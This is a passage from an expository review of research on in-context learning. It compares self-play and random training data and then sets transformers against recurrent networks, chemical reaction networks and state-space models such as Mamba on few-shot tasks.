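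After training, the researchers tested the learner on six tasks with examples in the prompt. It had to reverse a string, keep track of a stack, look up values in a list of pairs, add two numbers, find the largest of several numbers, and find the smallest. Performance improved with more examples on all six tasks and was almost perfect on the first three. In the addition task, where sums wrapped around at 256, the learner first gave common outputs and then copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it began getting the four lowest binary digits of the sum right, and by eight examples the four highest as well.

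Two fixed sources of artificial data did much worse. Random programs in the same language produced little sign of in-context learning. Random grammars, which generate nested phrases, gave strong results on looking up pairs but weak results on the other tasks.

Random programs failed as training data because hardly any of them do anything interesting. A sample of 164 million included some that produced arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The trained generator had produced all of these by round 512, after writing about half a million new programs. In a comparison of models with a million weights, the learner trained on random programs had a loss of 7.75 bits per byte on web text, barely better than the 8 bits it would get by treating all bytes as equally likely. Self-play reduced the loss to 5.34. The model trained on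 random programs may therefore have failed at the tasks because it had learned very little.

The random grammars are a more informative comparison, because a model trained on them predicted text and code better than the self-play model did but was worse at most of the in-context tasks. So lower loss on text doesn't guarantee better learning from examples, at least in models this small.

It seems, then, that in-context learning needs neither human language nor natural data, but that an unlimited supply of sequences isn't enough. The data need a wide variety of regularities that a network can learn. This is close to what Hahn and Goyal found with documents generated by random programs.

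But self-play doesn't show that models can learn in context without example-like patterns in their training data. A short program can read random numbers in a loop and print each one with some function of it, producing a list of demonstrations. The researchers describe the six tasks as completely held out, but also note that short programs could naturally express functions like the ones they tested. The learners had fewer than 25 million weights. The researchers also used the loss on web text and DNA to choose some training settings, though neither model trained on that data.

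### Conflicting results on recurrent networks

Researchers have disagreed about architecture since the first controlled experiments. Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in both LSTMs and transformers trained on GINC, their set of artificial documents with hidden concepts. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, so it stores all its information about the earlier text in a memory of fixed size.

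*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports the opposite for handwritten characters with numerical labels. The researchers gave LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks the same number of layers and weights as the transformer and tried many training settings, but none of them scored above chance on new characters. They were also worse than the transformer at memorising familiar characters, so they weren't just relying on memory instead of context.

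*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) compared 13 architectures on several tasks. In three tasks, every prompt presented a new problem, such as a new set of regression coefficients, so a network could succeed only by using the examples in the prompt. On the easiest versions, all 13 architectures learned to do this.

They then repeated the experiment with handwritten characters, where a network could also succeed by memorising the labels. The next table shows the results. The networks in the second and third rows are newer designs that avoid the usual kind of attention. In bursty sequences, the character to be labelled has already appeared.

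| Architecture | Only the examples give the answer (hardest versions) | Memorising also works |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers (GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs) | Among the best | Learned in context when enough sequences were bursty |
| Mamba, H3, Hyena, RWKV | Among the best on some or all tasks | Learned in context when enough sequences were bursty |
| RetNet | Among the best | Learned in context in 2 of 108 runs |
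| Recurrent networks | Competitive in a few runs | Usually memorised, but learned in context in their best runs |
| LightConv, which sees only a fixed window | Not among the best | Never learned in context |

The recurrent networks can therefore do the task that had seemed beyond them, though they rarely learn to. Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to luck with the training settings. No architecture learned in context without some bursty sequences in its training data.

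The difference between the tasks could explain almost all of the conflict. In GINC, a network has to infer which of a few concepts the text comes from, and it can do that with a short running summary of the evidence, as it could when tracking a coin's bias. The character task requires a network to hold eight pairs of images and labels before the query shows which pair is needed. A transformer keeps its activations for every position and can look back when the query arrives, while a recurrent network has to fit all eight pairs into its memory in advance. If that is difficult, the network could memorise the labels instead.

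Every network that Lee and colleagues trained on the characters reached nearly perfect training accuracy. But like predictors A and B, the networks behaved very differently on new prompts, partly because their architectures differed.

The 13 architectures also differed less when Lee and colleagues trained them to predict the text of simple children's stories. Most showed the sudden jump in the loss-difference score that Olsson and colleagues had linked to induction heads, although most of these networks have no attention heads. On prompts that asked whether a character was happy or sad, accuracy rose with the first few examples and then levelled off for nearly all of them. With the labels swapped, most architectures failed, including the transformers. The models had only about 33 million weights each, which is probably too few for us to learn much from them about few-shot learning from text.

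### Matching without attention

Attention lets a transformer compare the query with each earlier item. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, showed that a very different kind of system can do the same job. They simulated mixtures of chemicals that turn into one another at different rates. The input is a list z that contains several items and a query, and the rate of each reaction r depends on the whole list at once:

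$$k_r=\sigma\left(b_r+K_r^\top z\right)$$

Here σ keeps the rate positive, and training adjusts the numbers in K. Once the mixture settles, the final concentrations give the network's answer about which item matched the query. With five chemicals and four items, accuracy was close to 100 per cent, even for kinds of item absent from training. When the training data contained only a few kinds of item, the network memorised them and did badly on new ones, as small transformers do.

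The main limit was the number of adjustable values. The researchers estimate that matching a query to one of N items, each described by D numbers, takes about 2N(N+1)D adjustable values. A network with S chemicals has S(S−1)(N+1)D. For two items described by one number each, the task needs 12. A network with two chemicals has only 6, and it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A network with three chemicals has 18, and it succeeded.

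This shows that a system can match items without attention, but it does little to explain why language models learn to do so. Floyd and colleagues trained their networks directly on the matching task. The query was also an exact copy of one of the items, so the networks never had to apply a rule to anything new.

### State-space models trained on text

State-space models are a better test, because developers have trained them on the same kind of text as transformers. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model has a memory h of fixed size, which it updates with each new token x:

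$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t$$

In an early version called S4, A and B are the same at every step, so how much of a token the model keeps in memory can't depend on what the token is. In a later version called Mamba, A and B depend on the current token, so the model can keep a label in memory and leave out the filler around it.

This difference greatly affects in-context learning. In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) trained S4, Mamba and a transformer on regression problems. Mamba and the transformer closely matched least squares when prompts were no longer than those in training, while S4 did much worse. The researchers suspect this is because S4 can't select information. In Mamba and the transformer, the error fell steadily from layer to layer, which suggests that both improve an answer step by step.

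Grazzi and colleagues then tested Mamba models pretrained on ordinary text by next-token prediction. They used 27 tasks, including translation, grammar and naming capitals, with five examples in each prompt. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights did about as well as GPT-J and the Pythia transformers, and came close to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. It also beat RWKV, another network with a fixed-size memory, which was trained on the same corpus. These results are the strongest evidence that few-shot learning from text doesn't require a transformer, though the comparisons used existing models that differed in more than architecture.

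Mamba needs fewer layers than a transformer for some tasks. The transformers that Gibson and colleagues trained on Markov chains used two attention layers to count which symbols had followed the current one. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) reports that a single layer of Mamba can learn this kind of counting rule, which one-layer transformers don't learn efficiently. An important reason is that each Mamba layer includes a convolution, which combines a token with the ones just before it. A transformer needs a separate attention layer to do that first.

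Neither transformers nor state-space models are better at every task. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) found that state-space models matched transformers on standard regression and beat them on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. A hybrid of Mamba and attention did better than either alone on tasks where each struggled. Evo2 is also a hybrid, with both convolution and attention layers, so its results on DNA don't show that a model can learn in context without attention.
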